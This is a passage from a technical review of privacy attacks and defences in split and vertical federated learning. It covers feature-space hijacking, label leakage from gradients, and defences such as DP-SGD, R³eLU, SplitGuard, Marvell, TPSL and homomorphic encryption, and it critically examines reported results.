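Gawron and Stubbings plot the errors but don't give the values, and conclude that differential privacy can only delay the attack. The result at ε = 0.5 is weak support for this. An epsilon covers a fixed number of steps, so a client that keeps training with the same noise no longer has ε = 0.5. If the client stops training when its privacy budget runs out, the attack stops too. They also don't report σ, so it is unclear whether they raised the noise to keep ε at 10 over ten times as many steps.

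The attack's success at ε = 10 is more damaging, because 100,000 steps is only about 100 passes through the data and stronger privacy settings greatly reduce accuracy. Gawron and Stubbings do not measure the loss of accuracy, but in the CIFAR-10 test in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, private training lowered accuracy by 9.3 points even at ε = 10.

On Fashion-MNIST, they also removed one type of item at a time from the server's public images. When they removed T-shirts, the server still recovered the shapes of the client's T-shirts with or without the noise, but the noise blurred the logos. When they removed bags, the server reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes if there was no noise. With the noise, the bags came out blurred but roughly the right shape.

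Reducing the detail in the images before training worked better. Gawron and Stubbings compressed CelebA photographs with principal component analysis, which keeps a few main patterns of variation and discards the rest. With two or four components, the server could not produce identifiable faces even after 100,000 steps, though some distinctive features might survive. Detail that the client discards beforehand cannot reach the server, whatever gradients the server sends. But the classifier, which was meant to tell male from female faces, loses the same detail, and they do not report its accuracy. An attacker might still be able to infer whether a person is male or female without recovering a recognisable face.

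### Why the guarantee does not cover the activations

DP-SGD's guarantee covers only the client's trained parameters. But the server also receives the activation f(x) for every record x in every epoch, and the client adds no noise to these activations. For fixed parameters, the server can perfectly distinguish two images that produce different activations, so no finite epsilon bounds what it learns about an image.

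Suppose the client did no training and used a copy of the server's encoder E as its layers. Because the server trained E on public images, the parameters would contain nothing about the client's data, and ε would be 0, the strongest possible setting. The server could still decode every image the client sent. Hijacking moves the client towards this state. The client's layers only have to learn how digits or faces in general map to the encoder's representation, and differential privacy is designed to let a model learn general patterns, which any useful model must do. The noise slows this learning just as it slows learning the honest task.

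*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input privacy, which limits what the servers see during training, from output privacy, which limits what the released model reveals. The system uses differential privacy only for output privacy. For input privacy, each client splits its data into shares for three servers, and no server can read the data unless it colludes with another.

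Noise on the activations does change what the server receives. If the client clips its activations and adds Laplace noise scaled to the whole vector, the privacy guarantee holds even if a malicious server has steered the client's parameters, because the clipping and noise are applied after f. This requires the heavy noise described in the previous section. The much weaker noise that Pham and colleagues set one value at a time might not protect against hijacking. Their inversion attack did not interfere with the client's training, but a hijacker could train the client to repeat the same information across many activations and then average out the noise.

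### R³eLU: randomly switching activations off

Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, add noise to the whole vector of activations and test this defense against hijacking. In their setting, two companies hold different information about the same people. The server has the labels and some of the features, and the client has the other features. The server averages the two sets of activations before running the remaining layers.

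They replace the client's last activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a randomised version called R³eLU. For an activation v and Laplace noise n,

R³eLU(v) = max(0, v + n) with probability p, and 0 with probability 1 − p.

The client first keeps only the K largest activations, clips them to a maximum of C and sets the rest to zero. Two such vectors can differ in at most 2K places by at most C each, so the L1 sensitivity is 2KC, and noise of scale 2KC/ε_l satisfies differential privacy with ε_l. The probability of keeping activation i is

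pᵢ = 1/2 + (vᵢ/v_max) · (e^(ε_p/K) / (1 + e^(ε_p/K)) − 1/2),

where v_max is the largest activation. Larger activations are slightly more likely to survive, and the pattern of survivors uses up a further ε_p. Mao and colleagues therefore claim ε = ε_p + ε_l for each vector the client sends.

The accuracies they report are hard to reconcile with this formula. They set C to 10 and K to half the activations, and divide ε equally between the two parts. Their MNIST client sends 64 activations, so K is 32. With ε = 1 for one vector, the noise scale is 2 × 32 × 10 / 0.5 = 1,280, while the activations never exceed 10. The probability of keeping an activation is between 0.500 and 0.504, so the selection is almost random. The classifier nevertheless reached 76.6%. The server holds half of each digit image, which may account for much of that score, but Mao and colleagues do not report the accuracy from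 that half alone. The experiments may also have used less noise than the formula requires.

| Dataset | Protection | Task performance | Hijacking error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.00% | 0.021 |
| MNIST | ε = 1 | 76.60% | 1.944 |
| MNIST | ε = 4 | 94.12% | 1.921 |
| MovieLens | None | 56.62% | 0.0003 |
| MovieLens | ε = 1 | 50.56% | 4.490 |
| MovieLens | ε = 4 | 50.73% | 0.272 |
| BookCrossing | None | 61.70% | 0.0002 |
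| BookCrossing | ε = 1 | 58.42% | 6.127 |
| BookCrossing | ε = 4 | 59.26% | 0.248 |

MovieLens and BookCrossing contain film and book ratings, and performance on them is the share of cases in which the right item appears among ten recommendations. On CIFAR-100, R³eLU lowered accuracy by 10.9 points at ε = 1 and by 1.8 points at ε = 4. On MNIST, it scored 76.6% at ε = 1, compared with 31.1% for plain Laplace noise, but its advantage disappeared at ε = 4, where plain noise scored 95.4%.

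The hijacking failed completely on MNIST, even at ε = 8, where the error was 1.91. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they do in the original attack, a server that always returned a uniform grey picture would have an error of at most 1. An error above 1.9 suggests that the attack broke down. A server that allowed for the noise, for example by passing its encoder's output through R³eLU while training the decoder, could do better. Zhu and colleagues adapted their attack to dropout in this way, but Mao and colleagues describe no such test. On the recommendation data, the protection weakened steadily as ε rose. The MovieLens error fell from 4.49 at ε = 1 to 0.10 at ε = 8, which is still far above the unprotected value.

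The claimed guarantee for a whole training run is also too optimistic. Mao and colleagues multiply the epsilon of each step by the sampling ratio γ, the batch size divided by the number of records, and obtain for T steps

ε_total = γε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + γεT(e^(γε) − 1).

With their batches of 32, MNIST's 60,000 training digits and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten epochs at ε = 1 would give a total of 0.36, less than the ε for sending one vector. But multiplying by γ is valid only if the server does not know which records are in each batch. Here the two companies must match their records person by person, so the server does know, and the epsilons for each record add up to 10 over the ten epochs. Jin and colleagues raise the same objection to another system for data divided in this way.

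### Using the delay to detect the attack

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *SplitGuard*, accept that adding noise to the client's gradients only delays hijacking, but argue that the delay is useful because it gives the client more time to notice the attack and stop training. Pasquini and colleagues had thought the attack would be hard to detect, because the client never sees the full network and the server can send it convincing outputs. SplitGuard avoids this problem by examining the gradients.

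The loss in the hijacking attack does not depend on the labels, so a hijacking server returns similar gradients whether the labels are right or wrong. The client therefore sends an occasional batch with random labels (10% of batches in the experiments) and compares the gradients. With an honest server, the gradients for these fake batches are longer and point in a different direction. Let F be the set of fake-batch gradients, R the set of normal ones, and R₁ and R₂ two random halves of R. Let φ be the angle between the sums of two sets and d the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

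S = [φ(F,R)·d(F,R) − φ(R₁,R₂)·d(R₁,R₂)] / [d(F,R) + d(R₁,R₂)],

then converts S to a score between 0 and 1. A low score suggests an attack. To avoid learning the wrong labels, the client does not update its own layers after a fake batch.

Erdoğan and colleagues tried several rules for deciding when to stop, each with a threshold of 0.9. Every rule caught all the attacks in 100 runs, but the faster ones also stopped many honest runs:

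| Rule | False alarms, MNIST | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-100 | Share of first epoch before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 1% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| Average of last 10 scores | 0% | 29% | 75% | 14–20% |
| Average of last 20 scores | 0% | 21% | 45% | 24–33% |
| Majority vote among groups of 5 | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |

SplitGuard had no consistent effect on accuracy and lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds. With the fastest detection rule, the server had recovered little more than noise by the time the client stopped. The majority-vote rule took about 520 batches to detect the attack on MNIST, roughly half as many as the server needs to reconstruct data accurately from an unprotected client.

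Noise on the client's gradients could widen this margin, since at ε = 10 the attack on MNIST was still doing poorly after 10,000 steps. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest combining noise with SplitGuard but do not test it. The client can calculate the score before it adds the noise, so the noise would not affect the comparison directly. But it would also slow the honest task, and SplitGuard works only once the model has learned enough for random labels to make a difference. False alarms were most common on CIFAR-100, where the model was least accurate. The noise therefore helps only if it slows the attack more than it slows detection.

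A server can also learn to recognise the fake batches. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu et al., 2023) describes SplitSpy, in which the server evades SplitGuard by training a second model on the real task and using it to spot wrongly labelled data. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) reports that, when SplitGuard isn't running, the evading attack is weaker than the original, so having to evade the detector may make the attack less effective. The client can make its fake batches harder to recognise by randomising only a few labels in each, or by using the U-shaped arrangement to keep the labels to itself.

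Later detectors leave the training data unchanged, so the server has no alterations to recognise. Fu and colleagues compare gradients for samples with the same label and samples with different labels. In honest training for classification, gradients are more alike when the samples share a label, but under hijacking they are not. In *SplitOut*, by Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), the client first trains the entire network briefly on 1% of its own data and records the gradients. During split training, an outlier detector checks whether the server's gradients resemble the recorded ones, and the client stops if most of the last ten gradients do not.

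SplitOut detected 98% to 100% of attacks, including every run of SplitSpy, within about 1% to 6% of the first epoch. It raised false alarms in 2% of honest runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The method works best when the client knows the server's architecture. With a different architecture, it needed more than half of the client's data to bring false alarms on the CIFAR datasets close to zero, so the client had to do much of the computing that split learning was meant to save. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists both of these later methods as defences against forged gradients.

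A detector can force a malicious server to return honest gradients, but the server can still run a passive attack such as SDAR or FORA. If the client stops training, the server also keeps the activations it has already stored. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues note that their detector and the two earlier ones may fail if the server trains honestly at first and attacks in a later epoch, because honest gradients also change as training progresses.

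Gawron and Stubbings propose preventing hijacking by having every party run certified training code in a secure environment. The client then has to trust whoever certifies the code and secures the machine, instead of the server's operator. *Make Split, not Hijack* (2024) instead uses function secret sharing, which divides the work between two servers.

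## Noise on gradients to hide labels: Marvell and TPSL

A company that advertises on an online media platform knows which users bought its product, and the platform knows what those users watched. They want to train a model that predicts purchases without sharing their records. In split learning, the platform can act as the client and the advertiser as the server, which holds the purchase labels and sends back gradients. The suspected attacker is now the client, which may try to infer the labels. In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed that the gradients reveal the labels almost perfectly, and proposed Marvell, which adds noise to the gradients to hide them.

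The two companies match their records before training, so the client knows which user each gradient belongs to. The U-shaped arrangement has the same weakness with the roles reversed.

### How a gradient reveals a label

Let z be the smashed data for one user and h(z) the score that the label holder's layers compute from it. The predicted probability of a purchase is p = 1/(1 + e^(−h(z))), and the label y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. With the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the score is p − y, so the client receives

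g = (p − y) · ∇h(z).

If the label holder has a single linear layer, ∇h(z) is its weight vector w, which is the same for every user. Suppose the model gives each of two users a 5% chance of buying. The gradient is 0.05w for the one who doesn't buy and −0.95w for the one who does. The buyer's gradient is 19 times as long and points the opposite way.

With more layers, ∇h(z) differs from user to user. On advertising data, Li and colleagues found that the length of ∇h(z) was similar for buyers and non-buyers, and that any two of these vectors were less than 90 degrees apart, so the gradient's length and direction both still leaked the label. The leak also persists as the model improves, because even interested users often don't buy and the model rarely becomes confident about a buyer. The client needs no labelled examples if it knows that most users don't buy, because it can assume that a gradient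 pointing the same way as most others belongs to a non-buyer.

Li and colleagues measure the leak by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attacker's score ranks a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. In *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Avazu, a large set of advertising clicks. An attack using only the gradient's length reached an AUC of 0.990. The finished model predicted clicks on new data with an AUC of only 0.752, so the gradients revealed labels far more accurately than the model could predict them.

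The same leak occurs with more than two classes. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, grouped gradients by direction and used one labelled example per class to assign a label to each group. They recovered every training label on six image datasets when the cut was just before the last layer. When the cut was right after the first layer, they still recovered 99.9% of the labels on MNIST and 74.5% on CIFAR-10.

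### Marvell: choosing the shape of the noise

Adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction is inefficient, because most of the noise falls in directions that do little to distinguish the classes. In a test on skin-cancer images, each gradient had 1,600 coordinates, but the two classes differed mainly along one line. Li and colleagues added noise with a total variance more than 20 times the squared length of the largest gradient in the batch. At 20 times, the noise along any one line has a standard deviation of only 0.11 of that length. An attacker who compared gradient directions still reached an AUC above 0.9.

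Marvell shapes the noise to defeat the best possible attacker. Ideally it would minimise the highest AUC that any scoring rule could reach, but this is hard to compute. Li and colleagues instead minimise

K = KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ P₁),

where P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of noisy gradients for positives and negatives, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how easily one can tell samples of the first distribution from samples of the second. They prove that, for K below 4, no attacker's AUC exceeds 1/2 + √K/2 − K/8. At K = 1 this limit is 0.875, and K has to fall to 0.01 before it reaches 0.55.

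Unlimited noise would bring K to zero and stop the model from learning, so Marvell works under a power limit:

q · tr(Σ₁) + (1 − q) · tr(Σ₀) ≤ s‖Δ‖².

Here q is the share of positives, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the noise for the two classes, and the trace tr adds up the variances of all coordinates. Δ is the difference between the average positive and the average negative gradient, and the label holder sets s. Noise on the rare class counts little toward the limit. The limit depends on Δ, so the noise grows or shrinks with the gap it has to hide.

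To solve the problem, Li and colleagues assume that each class's gradients follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. The best noise then has variance λ₁ along Δ and a variance λ₂, no larger than λ₁, in every other direction:

Σ = λ₂I + (λ₁ − λ₂) ΔΔᵀ/‖Δ‖².

The label holder only has to find four numbers, a λ₁ and a λ₂ for each class.

On the skin-cancer images, the attack AUC was close to 1 throughout training without protection and close to 0.5 with Marvell at s = 4. The gradients the client computes for its own earlier layers leaked no more than the gradients at the cut. Li and colleagues ran each noise method more than 20 times per dataset, with different amounts of noise, and scored each run by its 95th-percentile leak so that a few safe batches could not offset a bad one. For the same task performance, Marvell almost always leaked less than adding equal noise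 in all directions. Li and colleagues show the loss of performance only as curves.

A simpler method, max_norm, did about as well in these tests. It adds random noise to each gradient along that gradient's own direction, enough to make its expected squared length match that of the largest gradient in the batch. The largest gradient therefore gets no noise. In the example with p = 0.05, every buyer's gradient would arrive unchanged at −0.95w, while the others would scatter along the same line. An attacker could then pick out the buyers by looking for gradients of exactly that length. Real gradients vary more than this, but Li and colleagues warn that max_norm may fail against attacks they did not try.

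Marvell's bound depends on the Gaussian assumption and covers only an attacker who looks at one gradient per user. But the client receives a new gradient for the same user in every epoch, each with fresh noise, so it could average much of the noise away. The underlying gradient also changes as the model learns, however, and Li and colleagues leave open whether stored gradients would help an attacker.

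### TPSL: noise along one line, with a proof

Li and colleagues argued that differential privacy did not suit this problem, because the client knows whose records are in each batch and the label holder cannot pool the records' gradients. This is a good reason not to try to hide whether a user took part, but it doesn't prevent the label holder from hiding the user's label. Label differential privacy requires only the label to be hidden. Its definition compares two datasets that differ in a single label, and the attacker may know all the features.

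Yang and colleagues designed Transcript Private Split Learning (TPSL) to meet this definition for every message the client receives. They began with an attacker who also knows the label holder's layers. This attacker can compute g₀ and g₁, the gradients that labels 0 and 1 would produce, and choose the label whose gradient is closer to the one received. If the label holder adds noise R, the difference between the two squared distances is

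⟨g₁ − g₀, g_y − g_(1−y)⟩ + 2⟨g₁ − g₀, R⟩.

Only the part of R along g₁ − g₀ affects the attacker's choice. TPSL therefore adds noise in that direction alone and sends

g_y + u · (g_(1−y) − g_y),

with u drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. At u = 0 the client gets the true gradient, and at u = 1 it gets the gradient for the opposite label.

For the logistic loss, g₀ − g₁ is ∇h(z), so the client receives (p − y − n)∇h(z), where n is Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. This amounts to training on the noisy label y + n, which takes much less noise than protecting the activations. A label is one number that changes by at most 1, so ε = 1 requires noise of scale 1. For a vector of 64 activations between 0 and 1, the same ε required noise of scale 64 on every value.

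TPSL perturbs both the gradients sent to the client and the updates to the label holder's own layers. The privacy proof requires both because those layers are also trained on the labels and affect every later gradient. Adding noise to each separately would give a guarantee of 2ε, but the label holder can add noise once near the output and compute both from the result, which keeps the guarantee at ε.

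The total privacy loss does not grow with the number of batches as long as training uses each record only once. If training runs for several epochs, the label holder stores the value of u for each record and reuses it, so the client gains nothing by averaging gradients across epochs. This is an advantage over Marvell.

### Comparison with random label flipping

Randomised response, an older survey technique, satisfies the same definition by flipping each label with probability q, where ε = ln((1 − q)/q). At ε = 1, the label holder flips about 27% of labels, and at ε = 0.1 it flips 47.5%. Yang and colleagues compared this with Laplace noise on two sets of advertising data, using the attacker who knows the label holder's layers:

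| Dataset | ε | Laplace noise: task AUC | Laplace noise: attack AUC | Flipping: task AUC | Flipping: attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | 0.1 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.629 | 0.527 |
| Avazu | 1 | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.734 | 0.779 |
| Avazu | 10 | 0.752 | 0.962 | 0.752 | 1.000 |
| Criteo | 0.1 | 0.710 | 0.524 | 0.604 | 0.526 |
| Criteo | 1 | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| Criteo | 10 | 0.778 | 0.997 | 0.779 | 1.000 |

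At ε = 10, neither method protects the labels. At ε = 1, Laplace noise lowers task AUC on Avazu by about 0.011 and leaves a moderate leak. At ε = 0.1, the attacker is close to guessing, but on Avazu Laplace noise removes a third of the model's lead over guessing, and flipping removes half. Weaker attacks make the protection look better than it is. For example, the attack based on length scored only 0.578 on Avazu at ε = 1 with Laplace noise.

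Yang and colleagues attribute flipping's worse performance to bias. Laplace noise averages to zero, so the expected gradient is correct, while flipping pulls every gradient towards the opposite label. The bias matters more when positives are rare. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, trained decision trees on Criteo click logs in which about 3% of the labels are positive. With 27% of labels flipped, about 28% look positive, so a model trained on them greatly overestimates the chance of a click. They measured log loss, which penalises wrong probabilities as well as wrong rankings. Always predicting the average click rate scores 0.135 (lower is better), and training without privacy scored 0.123. Randomised response scored 0.129 at ε = 4, 0.204 at ε = 2 and 0.360 at ε = 1. None of the label-private methods they tried beat the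 constant prediction at ε = 2 or below.

AUC depends only on the ranking of predictions, so it does not measure this kind of damage. TPSL's Laplace noise should avoid the bias, but Yang and colleagues do not report log loss, which an advertiser who sets prices by predicted probability would need to know.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes PSLF, a method that recovers some of the accuracy lost by flipping labels. The label holder trains two sets of final layers, one on flipped labels to prevent leakage and another on the true labels to make better predictions.

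### What the client can infer without the gradients

Marvell and TPSL both let the client's layers learn to separate buyers from non-buyers, since the model would be useless otherwise. The client can therefore infer labels from its own activations without using the gradients. *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this attack on Criteo. ("Vertical federated learning" is the general name for training across parties that hold different information about the same people.) For each batch, the attacker finds the direction in which the activations vary most, scores each record by its distance from the average along that direction and splits the records into two groups. The larger group gets the negative label.

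This attack reached an AUC of about 0.78 without protection and about 0.75 with either Marvell at s = 8 or flipped labels at ε = 0.5. Sun and colleagues did not test TPSL's Laplace version, but any protection that keeps the model useful is open to the same attack.

The attack AUC never exceeded the model's AUC on new data, so the client learned roughly what the finished model could have predicted for anyone with the same features. Wu and colleagues argue that this isn't a failure of label privacy. They prove that no ε above zero can limit how accurately labels are guessed, because a good model predicts labels well. At ε = 0.1, one label-private model classified 97.0% of new MNIST digits correctly, and running it on the training digits recovered 96.2% of their private labels.

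Label differential privacy does limit the attacker's advantage over the best possible prediction from the features alone. With δ = 0, that advantage is at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

This is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24 at ε = 0.5 and 46 at ε = 1. The argument is sound, but it may not reassure a patient whose diagnosis a hospital's partner can now predict from other records. The argument also shows that the guarantee at ε = 1 is weak on its own, although simple attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

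The limit matters most when a model memorises its training labels. Liu and Lyu grouped activations instead of gradients, again with one labelled example per class and the cut just before the last layer:

| Dataset | Model's accuracy on new images | Labels recovered from training images | Labels recovered from new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 62.1% | 64.5% |
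| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 99.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Cancer tissue | 81% | 99.7% | 85.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the client recovered 81% of the training labels with a model that classified only half of new images correctly. This gap is too large to explain by prediction from the features, so the client's layers must have stored much of the label information. Label recovery is therefore not always limited by the model's performance on new data, although it was on Criteo. A small ε under TPSL would limit how far recovery can exceed that performance. Marvell does not limit this, because its noise averages out over training and the client's layers can still learn individual labels.

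Liu and Lyu also had the label holder train with DP-SGD, at epsilons from 0.1 to 58.6. Their gradient attack failed only at epsilons where the model also failed. DP-SGD adds noise to the updates of the label holder's parameters, so the gradients sent to the client probably had no noise added directly. The result shows that parameter updates are a poor place to add noise, but it is little evidence about Marvell or TPSL.

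### Attackers with a few labels

In an attack called model completion, a client with some labelled examples finishes the model itself. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes how the client puts a new, randomly initialised layer on top of its trained layers and fine-tunes the result on those examples. In a more aggressive version, the client also speeds up its own learning during training so that its layers learn more of the task.

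Sun and colleagues proposed a defence for the activations. The label holder adds a penalty to its loss, equal to α times the logarithm of the distance correlation between activations and labels. The resulting gradients push the client's layers to separate the classes less. With α between 0.002 and 0.005, the AUC of their attack fell to about 0.5 and the task AUC stayed near 0.78. At α = 0.03, the task AUC was 0.752 when the label holder had three layers and 0.708 when it had one. The label holder could also use Marvell to protect the gradients.

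This defence probably does not stop model completion. At α = 0.005, a label holder with a single layer still reached 0.776 from the same activations, so they still contained information about the labels. The attack of Sun and colleagues uses only one direction and no labels. A client with enough labelled examples could train a similar layer and recover the same information as the label holder.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that these attacks succeed mainly because the labels in common datasets match natural groups in the features. They broke this match by merging classes, for example by labelling digits only as odd or even, and report that the accuracy of the model completion attack on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%. But they rescaled the second figure, dividing the raw accuracy by the 50% expected from guessing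 between two classes and multiplying by the 10% expected with the original ten, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. The raw accuracy was about 93%, almost unchanged. On photographs of house numbers, however, the accuracy of the clustering attack fell from twice the rate of guessing to no better than guessing, so the argument holds for some attacks and datasets.

Their defence is to move the cut so that the label holder runs more of the layers. Moving it by three layers had these effects:

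| Dataset | Clustering attack before | After | Model completion before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| House numbers | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |

The task accuracy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues say the attacks were reduced to guessing, but the model completion attack on house numbers was still right more than six times as often as a guess. They also acknowledge that a shallower cut exposes more of the client's raw data, so the two parties have conflicting interests in where to cut the model.

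### Recent work on label protection

*LEA* (2026) presents a clustering attack that needs no labelled examples and still works against gradient noise and compressed gradients. Recent defences also go beyond plain noise. *LADSG* (2025) replaces the true gradients with similar substitutes, trains on anonymised labels and checks for abnormal gradients. On six datasets, it reduced attack success by up to 60% and accuracy by less than 5%. *VMask* (2025) masks layers of the model to prevent model completion attacks, and lets the label holder choose the level of label privacy. The paper criticises noise for its poor trade-off between privacy and accuracy, and encryption for the amount of computation it needs.

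Label leakage is more serious in language models. When a model learns to predict the next word, its labels are the text itself, so an attacker who recovers them can read the training data. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) describes an attack that searches for the sequence of words whose gradients match those the attacker received. The attacker already has the activations and only has to find the labels, which is easier than reconstructing both. The paper's defence leaves some words out of the loss, rescales the gradients at random and randomises their direction, and is designed to keep them useful for training.

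A client that holds the labels can also use noise that cancels. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024), the client splits each gradient into two noisy parts and sends them to two servers. Backpropagation is linear for fixed activations, so the client can combine the servers' results and remove the noise. In a test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model learned as fast as it did without protection. A classifier trained on the first server's gradients predicted 50.4% of new labels correctly, where chance is 50%. The two servers must not collude, and the activations need separate protection because simple clustering of the activations also revealed the labels.

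## Homomorphic encryption of activations: from Split Ways to CURE

Noise protects activations by degrading them, so the server's layers must also work with degraded data. Homomorphic encryption avoids this. The client encrypts its activations, the server runs its layers on the encrypted values, and only the client can decrypt the result. *Split Ways* applied this to the heartbeat data that Abuadbba and colleagues had tried to protect with Laplace noise. Accuracy fell by 2.65 percentage points, one pass through the data took hours instead of seconds, and the server could still work out the activations from the gradients.

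### Computing on encrypted numbers

Most of the systems below use CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, who introduced it in 2016. The client creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key, which it keeps for decrypting. In simplified form, encryption works as follows.

1. The client packs up to N/2 numbers into one polynomial with N coefficients, where N is a power of two. With N = 4,096, a single ciphertext (encrypted message) has room for 2,048 numbers, each in its own slot.
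2. It multiplies the numbers by a large scaling factor Δ and rounds to whole numbers. With Δ = 2²¹, about 2.1 million, 0.3 becomes roughly 629,146.
3. It hides the result with a random mask and a little noise, keeping only remainders after division by a very large number q.

The security comes from the noise. *Activate Me!* (2025) explains the underlying problem, learning with errors, which is to find a secret vector s given a matrix A and a vector b that satisfy As + e = b mod q. Without the small error e, ordinary linear algebra would solve it. CKKS relies on a version with more algebraic structure, which *ReBoot* (2025) describes as resistant to quantum computers.

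The server can add two ciphertexts, multiply them slot by slot, or rotate one so that every value moves by a fixed number of slots. These operations are enough to compute a linear layer. For a weighted sum of 256 activations, the server multiplies the activations by the weights slot by slot. It then rotates the result by 128 slots and adds it to the unrotated copy. It repeats this step with 64 slots, then 32, and so on down to 1, and after eight rounds one slot contains the total.

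Each multiplication also multiplies the scaling factors. The product of 0.3 and 0.5 comes out as 0.15 × Δ², so the server divides by about Δ to bring the scale back down, a step called rescaling. The client builds q in advance as a product of prime numbers, and each rescaling uses up one prime. When none are left, the server cannot do more multiplications. The depth is the number of successive multiplications the primes allow. More depth requires a larger q, and a larger q requires a larger N for the same security, which slows down every operation. Bootstrapping can refresh a ciphertext that has no primes left so that the server can keep multiplying, but it takes a great deal of computation.

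Decrypted results are approximate because the rounding errors and the noise remain in the last digits. A larger Δ makes these errors smaller relative to the numbers.

### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

A server that can only add and multiply encrypted numbers can only compute polynomials. ReLU depends on the sign of its input, which the server cannot read. No polynomial matches ReLU exactly, because a polynomial that equals 0 for every negative number equals 0 everywhere. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has the same problem. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs exponentials, which are not polynomials either.

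A developer can approximate ReLU with a polynomial over the range of values that the network normally produces. A higher degree gives a closer match but needs more depth, and outside the chosen range the approximation can be wildly wrong. Alternatively, the developer can train the network with a simple polynomial from the start. Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, use

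σ(z) = (αz)² + z,

where α is a number that the network learns. This function needs only one multiplication of ciphertexts, but it does not resemble ReLU closely. With α = 1, an input of −10 gives 90, while ReLU gives 0. A network that already works with ReLU would fail if someone simply swapped the functions, so it has to learn new weights.

### Split Ways: one encrypted layer

*Split Ways* leaves every non-linear step to the client, so it doesn't need polynomial activation functions. It uses the U-shaped arrangement and a smaller version of Abuadbba and colleagues' network. The client runs two convolutional layers with leaky ReLU and max pooling, which turn each heartbeat into 256 activations. The server's single fully connected layer computes five scores from these activations, one for each type of heartbeat.

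Before training, the client sends the server its public key and the settings of the scheme. Each training step then runs as follows.

1. The client computes the activations a for a batch of four heartbeats, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes the scores s = aW + b on the encrypted activations, using its own unencrypted weights W and biases b, and returns the encrypted scores.
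3. The client decrypts the scores, applies softmax and computes the loss J.
4. The client sends ∂J/∂s and ∂J/∂W to the server, both unencrypted.
5. The server updates W and b and returns ∂J/∂a, also unencrypted.
6. The client updates its convolutional layers.

The encrypted computation contains only one layer of multiplications, so a short list of primes is enough. These are the results on the MIT-BIH heartbeats after ten epochs:

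| N | Sizes of the primes (bits) | Δ | Test accuracy | Time per epoch | Data exchanged per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | – | – | 88.06% | 8.56 seconds | 33 MB |
| 8,192 | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 2⁴⁰ | 85.31% | 14.0 hours | 37.84 TB |
| 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 40 | 2²¹ | 80.63% | 13.6 hours | 22.42 TB |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 20 | 2²¹ | 85.41% | 4.2 hours | 4.49 TB |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 40 | 2²⁰ | 80.78% | 5.0 hours | 4.57 TB |
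| 2,048 | 18, 18, 18 | 2¹⁶ | 22.65% | 1.4 hours | 0.58 TB |

According to the abstract, encryption "only reduces accuracy by 2.65%". This is a drop of 2.65 percentage points, from 88.06% to 85.41%, or 3.0% of the unencrypted accuracy.

At the most accurate setting, an epoch took about 1,750 times as long as without encryption. Part of the slowdown comes from hardware, because the unencrypted model ran entirely on a graphics card while the encrypted server layer ran on an ordinary processor. The paper reports data in "Tb" and "Mb", which probably mean terabytes and megabytes. Sending 256 four-byte activations and as many gradients for each of the 13,245 training heartbeats takes 27 megabytes, close to the 33 reported for unencrypted training. Both parties ran on the same machine, so the times don't include delays from a real network. Sending 4.49 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection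 would take ten hours per epoch, more than twice as long as the computation.

Judging by the layer sizes, the client offloads only about 2% of the forward pass, since its own convolutions need about 55,000 multiplications per heartbeat and the server's layer needs 1,280. Encrypting the activations probably takes the client far longer than computing that 2% itself. The arrangement could still make sense if the server's owner wanted to keep the last layer secret, but not as a way to reduce computation on a weak device.

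*A More Secure Split* reduces the traffic with batch encryption, which packs each activation's values for a whole batch into one ciphertext. This made training 23% to 35% faster and cut the data exchanged by a factor of up to 13.

### Where the accuracy went

The 2.65 points leave out most of the accuracy lost on the way to an encrypted model:

| Data and network | Activations per record | Accuracy without encryption | Best accuracy with encryption |
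|---|---|---|---|
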